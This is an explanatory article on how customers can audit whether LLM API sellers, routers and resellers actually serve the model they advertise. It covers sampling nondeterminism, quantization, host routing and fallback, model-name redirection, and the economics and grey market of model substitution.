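# Auditing whether a language model service delivers the model it advertises: fallback, mixed providers and selective routing

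## What does a customer buy when they pay for a named model?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. The strongest models are too big for most customers to run, so companies run them in data centres and sell access through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for sending requests from one program to another. The customer names a model in each request, and the price depends on which model they name. Auditing the service means checking, from outside, whether the named model produced the answers.

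Sellers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model handles as one unit. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a request of 1,000 tokens with an answer of 500 costs 2.8 cents. Most models keep no memory between requests. The customer's software therefore sends the whole conversation again with every new message, as Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. This makes long conversations expensive. It also lets a different model take over at any turn, because each request contains everything needed to continue the conversation.

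### From developer to customer

The company that trains a model is its developer. Training produces the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to text. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access themselves or through a few partners. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude Fable 5.2 on its own platform and through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Other developers publish their weights, so any company with enough hardware can become a host, running the model and selling its answers. An endpoint is an address at which one seller offers one named model. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper that proposes a test for substitution, examined 21 endpoints for a single open model, Qwen3.8-27B.

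All 21 were reachable through OpenRouter. It is a router, or gateway, which takes requests in one format and forwards them to hosts or developers. A reseller, or relay, sells access through accounts it holds with somebody further up the chain. There are many of these intermediaries, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a survey covering 428 low-cost routers.

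A customer can pay a reseller that calls a router, which then picks a host. Only the host knows which weights ran. In *From Models to Services*, a review of security research on model services, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) conclude that a customer who buys through an intermediary cannot verify the model without some extra mechanism.

### A name stands for a distribution of answers

The weights do not store answers. Given the text so far, the model calculates a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random, appends it to the text and starts again. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the usual rule:

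$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. Suppose there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. The higher-scoring token is drawn 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches 0, its probability approaches 100%.

Multiplying these probabilities along a whole answer gives the probability of that answer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses these answer probabilities to define a model for an audit. The advertised model is a distribution $P_{spec}(y|x)$, which assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The seller is honest if the endpoint's actual distribution, $P_{actual}(y|x)$, is the same for the prompts that customers send. Under this definition, a customer who pays for a named model is buying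 answers sampled from the advertised distribution.

A single answer is very weak evidence of which model produced it, so an audit has to consider many answers together. Two calls to the advertised model with the same prompt can return different answers, and two unrelated models can both answer a greeting with "Hello! How can I assist you today?" An odd or clumsy answer doesn't prove that the model was substituted, because the genuine model occasionally produces one too.

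A model can answer the same request differently even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove chance. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical requests at temperature 0 and got distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and about 9% with the much smaller llama3.1-8b. Computers round off numbers, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on which other customers' requests the machine is processing in the same batch. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a tiny difference in an early token can lead to an entirely different chain of reasoning. Cai and colleagues compared hosts' temperature-0 answers with those of a copy they ran themselves, using 100 prompts and two small open models, and the answers never matched exactly.

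### The serving configuration

A model's output distribution depends on both its weights and its serving configuration, meaning the numerical precision, software, sampling settings and hidden instructions the host uses to run it.

Precision has the largest effect on cost. Hosts can quantize a model, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. A model with 27 billion weights fills 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 27 gigabytes at 8. OpenRouter lists precision levels from 4 bits to 32, plus "unknown", and lets customers filter hosts by level. It warns that quantized models may do worse on certain prompts.

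Sampling settings include the temperature, cutoffs that rule out unlikely tokens, and penalties that discourage repetition. The system prompt is a block of instructions placed before the customer's own message. *API-TAIL* reports that hosts choose all of these, usually without documenting them, and that even one developer's own endpoint applies a fairly strong repetition-type penalty by default.

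These choices have detectable effects on a model's output. Zhang and colleagues asked pairs of hosts that offered the same model to generate random numbers and strings, and could tell the hosts apart in 14 of 15 pairs. If honesty required identical output distributions, hardly any two hosts of an open model could both be honest. Zhou and colleagues offer a more workable definition, under which a service has integrity when the distribution it serves stays within an agreed distance of the contracted one and the bill matches the published price for the tokens actually used. The agreed distance allows for harmless numerical differences. The contract should set that distance, and much of the argument about "fake" models is about how large it should be.

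### Three gaps between the advertised and the delivered model

Write $P$ for the distribution of the advertised model, $R$ for that of some other model, and $\epsilon$ for the share of requests that the other model answers. Zhang and colleagues describe the service that the customer sees as a mixture:

$$Q_\epsilon = (1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon R$$

When $\epsilon = 1$, another model answers every request, which is full substitution. When $\epsilon$ is between 0 and 1, the substitution is partial. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, for example, the named model answers nine requests in ten, and the customer has no way of knowing which answers came from another model.

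In the remaining gap, the right weights answer every request, so $\epsilon = 0$, but an unusual serving configuration has changed $P$ itself, which the formula does not show. A customer may dislike the result just as much as substitution. A changed setting tends to shift all the answers a little in the same direction, whereas partial substitution mixes a few answers from another model into an otherwise normal batch.

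The boundaries look clean on paper. Four cases show where they blur.

Papers differ on whether a host that serves an 8-bit copy of the advertised weights is delivering the advertised model. Cai and colleagues count any quantized version as an alternative model, and so as a possible substitution. *API-TAIL* treats hosts that advertise 8-bit floating-point weights as honest and puts only those with 4-bit weights in a separate group. Measurements of the harm don't settle the question, because the loss varies by model and test. Cai and colleagues found that an 8-bit copy of Llama-3-70B scored 77.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 78.2% for the original, while the smaller Llama-3-8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on a test of competition mathematics. The most natural reading is that an 8-bit copy is the right model served differently, and that serving it becomes a breach when the seller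 has promised higher precision or the loss exceeds what a buyer would reasonably expect from the name.

Redirecting a retired model name to a newer model is full substitution by the formula, even when the provider announces it. According to xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, the company began redirecting requests for several old models to newer ones on that date. A program that still asks for grok-3 gets an answer from grok-4.3, with reasoning switched off and at grok-4.3 prices. xAI announced the change, so it isn't covert, but a customer who missed the notice sees no error message, only different answers and a different bill. Databricks, which resells other developers' models, has a stricter policy. Its *AI models maintenance policy* allows a retired name to be redirected only if the replacement costs the same and is backwards compatible. Otherwise, requests to the old name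 fail. Gemini 3.6 Flash met both conditions, and requests for it have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since November 19, 2026.

Some model names don't refer to a fixed model. Duke University offers its staff and students an alias, duke-current, which it promises to keep pointed at a capable, up-to-date model. Users who request duke-current are asking for whichever model the alias points to at the time, so Duke can change the model and still deliver what it advertises.

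The third case is a disclosed fallback, in which a second model answers when the first fails or refuses to. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes one for requests blocked by a safety filter, which API customers have to turn on. After a fallback, the response names the model that answered and marks the handoff, and Anthropic charges each billable attempt at the rate of the model that ran it. Under the formula this is partial substitution, with $\epsilon$ equal to the share of requests that fall back, but the customer seems to have no grounds for complaint.

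Cai and colleagues argue that even well-meant substitutions break the implicit contract if the seller keeps them secret. Secretly switching to a better model than the one on the bill can still cause problems, though many customers would welcome the improvement. A company may have tested its product against the named model. A scientist may have published results under that model's name, and nobody can reproduce them if a different model produced them. Zhou and colleagues' definition leads to the same conclusion, because the distance between two distributions doesn't depend on which one is better.

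The harmless cases differ from the others mostly in what the seller said beforehand, which no statistical test can measure. A test of the answers would flag xAI's published redirect and a secret one in the same way, so someone has to read the price list and the documentation before calling a difference a deception.

### What a response reveals

An API response contains more than the model's answer. In a minimal example from OpenAI, the request names gpt-6.2-astra and asks for a one-sentence hello. The response includes the greeting, the model's name and a count of 19 input tokens. OpenAI's *Chat* reference lists two other items that can help an auditor: log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to up to 20 of its most likely tokens at each step, and a system fingerprint, which is a short code for the configuration of the machines behind the service. OpenAI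 now marks the fingerprint as deprecated.

The model field in a response is a string of text that the seller's software fills in. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) recorded the field over 200 calls to each of several developers' own APIs, and the returned name always matched the requested one, even for mistral-large-latest, an alias whose wording suggests it refers to the newest version. The field can therefore repeat the customer's request without identifying a particular set of weights. An intermediary can also write whatever it likes in the field. New API, a software package for running a relay, documents responses in OpenAI's format, including a system fingerprint. A matching name is therefore almost no evidence of which model responded, but a mismatch is more useful because a seller has little reason to report one falsely.

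Token counts are slightly better evidence, because models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. In Anthropic's sample fallback response, the request counts as 535 input tokens for Claude Fable 5 and 412 for Claude Opus 4.8. But the seller reports the count, as it does the name. Lin and colleagues treat changes in the fingerprint and in the number of cached tokens during a conversation only as supporting signs of a switch.

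Log-probabilities are the most informative of these items. They show part of the model's output distribution, whereas an answer is only one sample from it. Cai and colleagues judge them the strongest evidence available from software, but 4 of the 11 services they checked in March 2025 returned none. A provider determined to cheat could also return genuine log-probabilities by sending any request that looks like a test to the real model.

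The customer's remaining option is to ask the model what it is, but the answers are unreliable because models pick up names from their training data, which now contains a great deal of text written by other models. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. In the conversations that *STEMMA* (2026) examined, the wrong names were mostly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A customer who receives the advertised model from a smaller developer may well be told that it comes from OpenAI, and wrongly conclude that the seller has cheated.

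Some newer models are better at identifying themselves. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models gave the correct family name in 314 of 320 trials, but none ever gave its exact model name. Knowing the family doesn't help an auditor much when the most likely substitute is a smaller or older model from the same family. The seller can also dictate the reply through the system prompt. When Cai and colleagues added one sentence there telling models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba that they were LLaMA, built by Meta, the models usually said they were.

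## How can one advertised model be answered by several hosts or models?

A router that receives a request for a named model chooses where to send it, and a popular open model can have many hosts. *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) reproduces OpenRouter's scores for 32 companies that were hosting DeepSeek V4 Flash on 7 September 2026. One of them answers each request for that model, and the next request may go to another. Most routing rules exist to keep requests from failing. Some also lower the bill, and a few let a different model answer.

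OpenRouter applies its rules as a service. Other organisations run similar rules with free software such as LiteLLM. The operator lists deployments, which can be endpoints at outside hosts or models on the organisation's own machines, and the software chooses among them. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports over 240 million downloads of LiteLLM from one software library and 1.25 million of New API, the relay package.

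### Load balancing across hosts

Load balancing means spreading the requests for one model over several hosts. OpenRouter used to do this mostly by price. Under the rule in OpenRouter's *Models & Routing*, an older version of its documentation, the router set aside any host with a significant outage in the last 30 seconds. It then drew one of the cheapest remaining hosts at random, with a probability proportional to the inverse square of its price. A host $h$ with price $p_h$ therefore received this share of requests:

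$$w_h = \frac{1/p_h^2}{\sum_k 1/p_k^2}$$

If three stable hosts charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens, their weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/9, which gives them about 73%, 18% and 8% of the requests. The customer pays $1.35 per million tokens on average. Someone who sends 20 separate requests has an 18% chance of never reaching the $3 host, so a short test can miss it.

OpenRouter has since replaced this rule with an estimate of what a good response would cost at each host, based on recent traffic. The inputs include the price customers actually pay, the speed, the wait before the first token, how often the host rejects requests, how often it fails, and whether its tool calls (structured requests to run some other program) are well formed. Hosts close to the best share most of the traffic, and the router still picks one at random for each request. Hosts far behind keep a small share so that the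 router can detect improvement, but a host with far more errors than its competitors gets no traffic until it recovers.

These shares can change within minutes. Two audits an hour apart may therefore sample different mixtures of hosts, even if every host has kept the same model running. In the notation of the previous section, a customer who leaves the choice to the router receives

$$Q = \sum_h w_h P_h$$

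where $P_h$ is the output distribution of the named model as host $h$ serves it. Every $P_h$ can come from the right weights and $Q$ will still differ from any single one of them. This looks a lot like partial substitution from outside, and it's the main reason to test one endpoint at a time.

As an exception to the random draw, follow-up requests in a conversation stay with the same host while its prompt cache is warm. A warm cache still holds the host's saved work on the earlier text, and the host can charge less for reusing it.

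Load balancing is meant to improve reliability and reduce cost. The best figures on its value come from *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of traffic from the last quarter of 2025 on AI Ping, a service that routes requests for open models. About 1.5 million requests for Qwen3-32B cost 4,577 yuan with routing, 37.8% less than the 7,355 yuan they would have cost at official prices. For DeepSeek-V3.2, routing raised average output speed by about 90% compared with the official service. Several of the researchers work for the AI Ping team, a conflict of interest that the paper declares. More seriously for an auditor, the comparison covers only cost and speed, so some of the cheaper or faster hosts may have given worse answers.

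### Why hosts of the same open model differ

All hosts use the same weights file, but each decides how to run it. One decision is the context length, the maximum amount of text the model can take into account at once. Longer contexts use more memory per request, so a host can serve more customers on the same hardware by setting a lower limit. Speed depends on the hardware and on how many requests the host processes together. Features such as tool calling depend on the software around the model. The model writes a tool call as text in a particular format, and the host's parser converts it into the structured call that the customer's program expects. A faulty parser can corrupt a call that the model wrote correctly.

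Of the 29 hosts that AI Ping listed, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3.1. Li and colleagues found that most hosts' list prices for popular models were within 5% of the official price, while speed, context length and supported features varied much more.

Hosts differed widely in the features they supported. The team tested 18 hosts with requests in two common formats. On average, 12.2 hosts per model accepted the format that OpenAI introduced, but only 3.6 accepted Anthropic's. Some hosts answered more than a million calls with fewer than 0.3% counted as slow, while others approached 5% on less traffic, though the paper doesn't publish its threshold for "slow". It also reports that some hosts shortened the context window, but doesn't give the sizes. The researchers treat context length as a pass-or-fail condition, which seems right, because speed and a low price don't help if the 200-page contract you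 need read won't fit.

Hosts also change over time, so a measurement from launch week can be out of date a month later. For several models, the wait for the first token was shorter in the last week of the study than in the first week after a host listed the model, presumably because hosts tuned their systems.

These differences also affect answer quality, as the scores for DeepSeek V4 Flash show. The scores are averages over 32 days on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and TAU-Bench Airline, which measures tool calling in simulated airline customer service.

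| Host | GPQA Diamond | TAU-Bench Airline |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (the developer) | 90.2% | 81.3% |
| SiliconFlow | 90.0% | 75.4% |
| Together | 86.9% | 75.0% |
| Sail Research | 70.8% | 75.2% |
| DigitalOcean | 75.3% | 58.4% |

Most hosts scored within a few points of DeepSeek on the science questions but fell 5 to 7 points short on tool calling. Moustafa, who runs an AI assistant on open models through OpenRouter, attributes such gaps to each host's precision, optimisations and tool parsers. That fits the general pattern, since a slightly worse parser would lower tool-calling scores without affecting science scores. It doesn't obviously fit Sail Research, which did about as well as other hosts on tool calling but fell nearly 20 points short on science. Moustafa assumes that all 32 hosts run identical weights. The scores can't confirm this, because heavy quantization or a different model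 could also cause a large drop.

### Pinning a host

A customer who wants to avoid a mixture can restrict which hosts are used, but several of the settings do less than their names suggest. OpenRouter's `order` field lists the hosts to try first, but if they all fail, the request goes to other hosts because `allow_fallbacks` is true by default. The `only` field limits the request to certain hosts, but if two or more of them can serve the model, the router still picks one at random. Setting `allow_fallbacks` to false without an `order` restricts each request to whichever host ranks highest at that moment, and the ranking can change before the next request.

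Listing a single entry in `order` and setting `allow_fallbacks` to false comes closest to pinning. The entry still has to be specific, since DeepInfra, for example, offers Gemma 4 31B at an 8-bit endpoint, `deepinfra/fp8`, and at another called `deepinfra/turbo`, and the bare name `deepinfra` matches both. Even with these settings, any private endpoints the customer's organisation has stay eligible.

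By default, the router may send a request to a host that doesn't support one of the customer's settings, and that host may ignore the setting. For a few features, including tools and structured output formats, the router prefers hosts that support them. For other settings, the customer has to set `require_parameters` to true to exclude hosts that don't support them. Otherwise, one host might apply an unusual sampling setting while another ignores it, and the two would appear to be running different models.

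Pinning makes a request somewhat less reliable, because it fails if the chosen host fails. Pinning also controls only where OpenRouter sends the request. OpenRouter can't control what the host then does with it, including whether the host passes it on to someone else.

### Retries and cooldown

Hosts report failures with numeric status codes. Code 429 means that the customer, or the router acting for the customer, has sent too many requests, and codes from 500 to 599 mean that something went wrong at the host. When OpenRouter receives any of these codes, it automatically tries the next host for the same model. Requests to its video service, however, go to one endpoint and fail if that endpoint rejects them.

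LiteLLM's *Router* describes retries across deployments, including deployments in different regions, with a fixed or exponential backoff (the wait before another attempt). A fixed wait might be one second every time, while an exponential wait might grow from one second to two and then four, which gives an overloaded host time to recover. Retries are meant to improve reliability. Any effect on cost is incidental and depends on what the next host charges.

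All of this relies on hosts reporting their failures correctly, and some don't. Li and colleagues saw hosts return the success code, 200, with an empty answer or with an error message instead of an answer. A router that checks only the code would count the request as a success and pass the result on to the customer, who might then blame the model for the host's failure.

Cooldown keeps the router from sending every new request to a host that has just failed. *Cooldown Landmines* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works in LiteLLM version 1.99.0. Suppose hosts A and B both serve a model, and A answers a request with a 429 error. LiteLLM writes a record that excludes A, for five seconds by default. It can do so after a single 429 when the group contains an alternative, although administrators can set a different threshold. Until the record expires, new requests go to B. If B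 is in cooldown too, they go to a fallback group if the administrator has set one up, and otherwise fail. When the record expires, A becomes eligible again.

The cooldown timer runs for its full length even if A recovers after one second. By default, all of a gateway's customers share the record, so one customer's burst of traffic can send everyone else's requests to the fallback model for the next few seconds, even those of a customer who sends one request a day. Cooldown improves reliability and avoids pointless attempts.

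### Fallback to another model

Retries and cooldown keep the named model and change only the host. Model fallback sends the request to a different model when no host can serve the first one. On OpenRouter this happens only if the customer supplies a list of acceptable models. According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, any error can make OpenRouter try the next model on the list, including a rate limit, an outage, a refusal by a content filter, or a request that is too long. The customer pays the price of the model that answered, and the response includes that model's name.

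Fallback triggered by request length matters in long conversations, where each request is longer than the last. A conversation could start with one model, exceed its context limit and continue with another, even without an outage.

Suppose a customer asks for model A, which two hosts serve, and lists model B as an alternative. The example below, with invented times, shows how that request could pass through a rate limit, a timeout and a model fallback.

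| Time | What happens | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The router picks host 1 and forwards the request | Nothing yet |
| 0.2 s | Host 1 returns a 429, and the router turns to host 2 | Nothing; the program is still waiting |
| 30.2 s | Host 2 has sent nothing for 30 seconds, so the router gives up on it | An unusually long wait |
| 30.2 s | No host is left for model A, so the router sends the request to model B | The same wait |
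| 33 s | Model B answers | A successful response, with B in the model field and B's price on the bill |

The customer never sees the 429 or the timeout. A program that reads only the answer's text would also miss the change of model, and its owner might first notice it on the bill. If B had failed too, the customer would have received B's error message, which could confuse someone who thinks they are using A.

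If the customer had listed no alternative model, they would have received an error after 30.2 seconds. If they had also pinned host 1 and turned off fallbacks, they would have received the 429 error after 0.2 seconds. A scientist running an experiment on model A should prefer either error to B's answer, but a store with shoppers waiting in a chat window would probably take B's answer.

LiteLLM also moves a request to another group of models after a set number of failed retries. The administrator writes the rules and can set different ones for each key or team, so whoever sends the request may not know that a fallback exists. Some gateways report a fallback separately from the model field. Cloudflare's gateway can add a `cf-aig-step` header to the response, with a value of 0 if the first model answered and 1 if the request fell back to the second. The header is somewhat helpful, but the information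 again comes from the gateway's operator.

Model fallback is mainly for reliability. It can raise or lower the bill, depending on which model the router tries next. A seller could also deliberately send requests to a cheaper model and describe each one as a fallback. To check, the customer would need the error from the first attempt, which the router has normally discarded by then.

### Automatic choice of model

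Some routers choose a model for every request, whether or not anything has failed. Their main purpose is to save money, and reliability is at most a side benefit. *SEAR* (Zhang, Zheng and Xu, 2026) explains that teams send simple tasks to cheap models and hard ones to strong models because prices differ by orders of magnitude and no single model is best for everything. The finance company Ramp has a router that matches each request to the cheapest model that meets the customer's performance needs, and it advertises average savings of 40%. LiteLLM offers one router that judges a request by its meaning and another that uses fixed rules about complexity, and tests both on a "cost ladder" of three Gemini models. OpenRouter also offers an Auto Router.

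A customer who selects an automatic router has asked the service to choose among models, so an answer from a cheap model is not a breach. Using the same router to answer requests for one particular model would be partial substitution.

OpenRouter has an option between automatic choice and fallback. Normally the router tries every host of the first model on a customer's list before trying any host of the second. If the customer sets `partition` to "none", OpenRouter pools the hosts of all the listed models and sorts them together, for example by speed. Gemini may then answer a request that lists a Claude model first, even when Claude is working. Customers have to choose this setting, but a developer who copies it from an example could assume the list is still in order of preference.

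### Pooled upstream accounts

Besides choosing between hosts or models, a seller can spread its customers' requests over several accounts with the same host. Before the V4.1 release, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed account limits of 500 simultaneous requests for V4 Pro and 2,500 for V4 Flash. If each account has its own allowance, a reseller with four accounts can run 2,000 V4 Pro requests at once, and can continue with three accounts if the host suspends one.

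Pooling also saves money, because customers rarely all need their full capacity at the same moment. The gateways that Gao and colleagues describe give each team its own key and quota but send all teams' requests to the same deployments. The University of Minnesota runs LiteLLM with team keys and charges each team for its costs. OpenRouter calls its pool "shared capacity". If a customer adds their own key for a host, OpenRouter tries that key before the pool.

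Pooling accounts doesn't by itself affect which model answers. If all the accounts are with one developer and give access to the same model, it doesn't matter to the customer which one the reseller uses for a request. But the accounts can also be with different sellers, one of which may run the model at lower precision or have its own fallback. The reseller's customers see a single endpoint in either case. The upstream host sees only the reseller's account, so a customer who complains to the host about a strange answer will probably find that it has no record under their name.

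### Redirection of model names

Redirecting a retired model's name to a newer model, as xAI did with grok-3, keeps customers' programs running. It also frees the hardware that the old model used, which cuts the developer's costs.

DeepSeek planned a redirection of this kind in September 2026 and then dropped the plan. In its release notice for V4.1 Flash, dated 10 September, the company announced that from 04:00 UTC on 14 September every request for `deepseek-v4-pro` would go to V4.1 Flash, at V4.1 Flash prices, until a V4.1 Pro was ready. DeepSeek (2026) justified this by saying that tests by several parties had put the new model ahead of V4 Pro in performance, cost and speed. Customers would have paid much less, since the price list in IT之家's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026) gives off-peak output prices of 13.5 yuan per million tokens for V4 Pro and 4 yuan for the Flash model.

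According to IT之家, DeepSeek announced on 11 September that the old model, V4 Pro, would stay available after the 14th, with billing unchanged. DeepSeek attributes the reversal to user demand in its *Change Log*.

DeepSeek's own test results suggest one reason a customer might have objected. V4.1 Flash beat V4 Pro on most of the tests the company reported for both, including Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, where it scored 90.6 to V4 Pro's 87.9. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, V4 Pro scored 42.7 without tools, while V4.1 Flash scored 36.8, or 39.1 on the text-only questions. A customer with expert-level questions could therefore have received worse answers from V4.1 Flash.

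The release notice still contains the original plan to redirect `deepseek-v4-pro` to Flash, and the headline of TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) presents the redirection as a fact. An auditor who read only those two pages would expect `deepseek-v4-pro` to return answers from Flash, and might mistake a genuine V4 Pro answer for an anomaly. DeepSeek did carry out two other redirections from the same notice. `deepseek-v4-flash` and `deepseek-v4-flash-vision-exp` now lead to V4.1 Flash, an arrangement that DeepSeek calls temporary.

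DeepSeek has also changed the models behind names that it was not retiring. Its change log lists at least ten changes to the model behind `deepseek-chat` between May 2024 and April 2026, two of them a week apart in September 2025. Even a name with a version number can switch models. On 13 August 2026, DeepSeek replaced the preview model behind `deepseek-v4-pro` with the finished release. After that, an auditor using reference answers collected from the official service in July would have been comparing hosts with a model that DeepSeek no longer served under that name.

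## What does a seller gain by substituting a cheaper model?

Every routing rule described so far leaves the choice of model with the seller, who also pays for the computing. A seller who charges for an expensive model and runs a cheap one keeps the difference, and the customer gets a plausible answer either way. Economists call it moral hazard when one party makes a choice that affects another party who can't see it.

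Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, give the example of a healthcare provider that pays a fixed rate per token for the most advanced model to summarise its medical notes. The seller can send some of the notes to a cheaper model and keep the savings. If a summary is bad, the customer will probably blame chance. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) works out when the more expensive model becomes worth its cost to the seller. It also considers a second hidden choice, how many tokens the model may use on a task. A seller who charges per task could run the advertised model and still save money by cutting its reasoning short.

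### The profit on one request

Suppose a reseller charges $p$ for a request. The genuine model costs the reseller $c_G$ per answer and the substitute costs $c_S$. If the substitute answers a share $\epsilon$ of requests, the average profit per request is

$$\pi(\epsilon) = p - (1-\epsilon)c_G - \epsilon c_S = (p - c_G) + \epsilon(c_G - c_S)$$

An honest reseller earns $p - c_G$, the price minus the cost of the advertised model. Any profit above that comes from substitution and grows in proportion to $\epsilon$, the share of answers replaced. If nobody could detect the swap, replacing every answer would be most profitable.

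*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenRouter's prices for 16 models in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, while Z.AI's GLM-4.7 cost $0.38 and $2. A request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens therefore cost $0.0225 with Opus and $0.00176 with GLM-4.7, so a seller that substituted GLM-4.7 for Opus would save about 2.07 cents per request.

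Now suppose the reseller buys Opus at list price and sells it at a 20% discount. It charges $0.018 and loses $0.0045 on every genuine answer. The share it has to swap to break even is

$$\epsilon^* = \frac{c_G - p}{c_G - c_S} = \frac{0.0045}{0.02074} \approx 22\%$$

The table gives the same calculation for other discounts and for two other substitutes from the same price list.

| Substitute for Opus 4.6 | Cost per request | Break-even share at 20% off | At 50% off | At 90% off |
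|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.0135 | 50% | Always a loss | Always a loss |
| GLM-4.7 | $0.00176 | 22% | 54% | 98% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | $0.00022 | 20% | 50% | 91% |

Customers would be least likely to notice Sonnet as a substitute, since it comes from the same developer, but the reseller has to use it for half of all requests to fund even a modest discount. GLM-4.7-Flash costs an eighth as much as GLM-4.7, yet substituting it instead of GLM-4.7 barely changes the break-even share at a 20% discount. When a substitute is already far cheaper than the genuine model, an even cheaper one saves the seller little more, so a calculating seller would choose the best of the cheap models.

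These figures are approximate because they assume that both models use the same number of tokens for the same text and that the reseller has no other costs. For a host with its own hardware, $c_G$ and $c_S$ are the costs of running each model, which outsiders rarely know.

### The gain and the risk

Substitution also carries a risk. Let $N$ be the number of requests in a month, $L$ the loss the seller would suffer if someone exposed it, and $D(\epsilon)$ the probability of exposure that month. An honest seller also runs some risk, $D(0)$, because tests raise false alarms. Substitution pays when

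$$N\epsilon(c_G - c_S) > \left[D(\epsilon) - D(0)\right]L$$

A reseller that handles a million requests like the one above each month and sends 10% of them to GLM-4.7 instead of the advertised model gains about $2,070 a month. If exposure would cost it $50,000 in refunds and lost customers, the substitution is profitable as long as it raises the monthly chance of exposure by less than about 4 percentage points. A relay that can close and reopen under another name might lose only $1,000, and would then profit even if someone exposed it every month.

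The seller can lower its risk by reducing $\epsilon$, because an auditor needs more queries to detect a smaller share. A high $D(0)$ also makes the test a poor deterrent, because honesty does little to protect a seller from accusation if the test often accuses honest sellers.

### When genuine access is cheap

The break-even example assumes that the reseller pays list price, but many discount resellers pay far less. Matt Lenhard investigated this trade in July 2026. According to a summary by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), these resellers, most of them apparently in China, pool API keys from various sources, abuse free trials, pass requests through companies' unprotected support chatbots, and sometimes pay with stolen cards. Lenhard relied mainly on a Chinese-language forum thread, which is good evidence that these methods exist but much weaker evidence of how common each one is.

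skybrian, in *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*, quotes Lenhard's example of a package that sold $3,333 of official Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. At roughly 7 yuan to the dollar, that is about $61, or 98% off. (Lenhard's own conversion, "$0.13 of usage per $1 spent", looks like a slip for 0.13 yuan per dollar of usage.) At that discount, the example request would sell for about $0.0004. A reseller who bought GLM-4.7 at list price would lose money even if it swapped every answer. It could make a profit with GLM-4.7-Flash, or with genuine Opus from accounts that cost it next to nothing, and the price alone can't tell you which.

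ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* describes a site called Poison Claude, which says it pools accounts that hold free credit, such as the $100 bonus for Amazon's Bedrock service. The site charges 5–15% of the official price. If such accounts cost a reseller 5% of list price, a genuine Opus answer costs $0.0011, which is less than a GLM-4.7 answer costs. In that case $c_G - c_S$ is negative, and substitution would reduce the reseller's profit.

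Other methods don't require fraud, though they may break the developer's terms. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, reports that relays typically charge 70–90% below official prices. Some resell other people's unused quota, exploit corporate and educational discounts, or divide one $200 monthly subscription among several users. Sharing a subscription saves money because heavy use under a flat fee costs far less than the same use at per-token prices. Qian also lists model swapping and the sale of customers' request and answer logs among the relays' sources of income. A buyer who wants to train a model on Claude's reasoning should pay more for genuine Claude answers, which would give the relay a reason not to substitute, at least on the requests whose logs are worth selling.

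It is uncertain how much of this happens. Qian says that systematic log harvesting remains unverified, and *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cautions that the report rests largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. Account abuse is better documented. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, also describes criminals who hijack AI accounts and resell access. Other people pay for the cheap tokens, and Fortune (2026) reports that free-trial abuse pushed one startup's cost of acquiring a customer up to $500.

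A discount is therefore some evidence of substitution, but not proof. Fang and colleagues tested seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. Their test flagged the cheaper version on five platforms and the more expensive version on one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the counts were two and one. Seven platforms is a small sample, and a flag shows only that the answers differ from the reference. Still, the Opus result is roughly what the profit formula would predict if resellers cut costs on their cheaper tiers.

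### Reputation and scarce capacity

Unlike relays, established routers such as OpenRouter charge standard rates under agreements with their suppliers, according to Qian, so they have no hidden loss to recover on each genuine answer. They also have more to lose, because customers who build software around a router may send it requests for years, and the profit on that future business is part of $L$.

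Even grey-market relays face some pressure of this kind. A Chinese commenter in *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?* describes the forum linux.do, where buyers rate relays on price, quality and availability, and the website hvoy.ai, which runs automated tests on them. The ten busiest relays that Lenhard tracks get a combined 3.6 million visits a month, so the largest probably have regular customers to lose. Alea Research's *Surplus Intelligence* describes a resale market for AI answers that offers no proof of which model ran and instead limits new accounts to trusted sellers by default.

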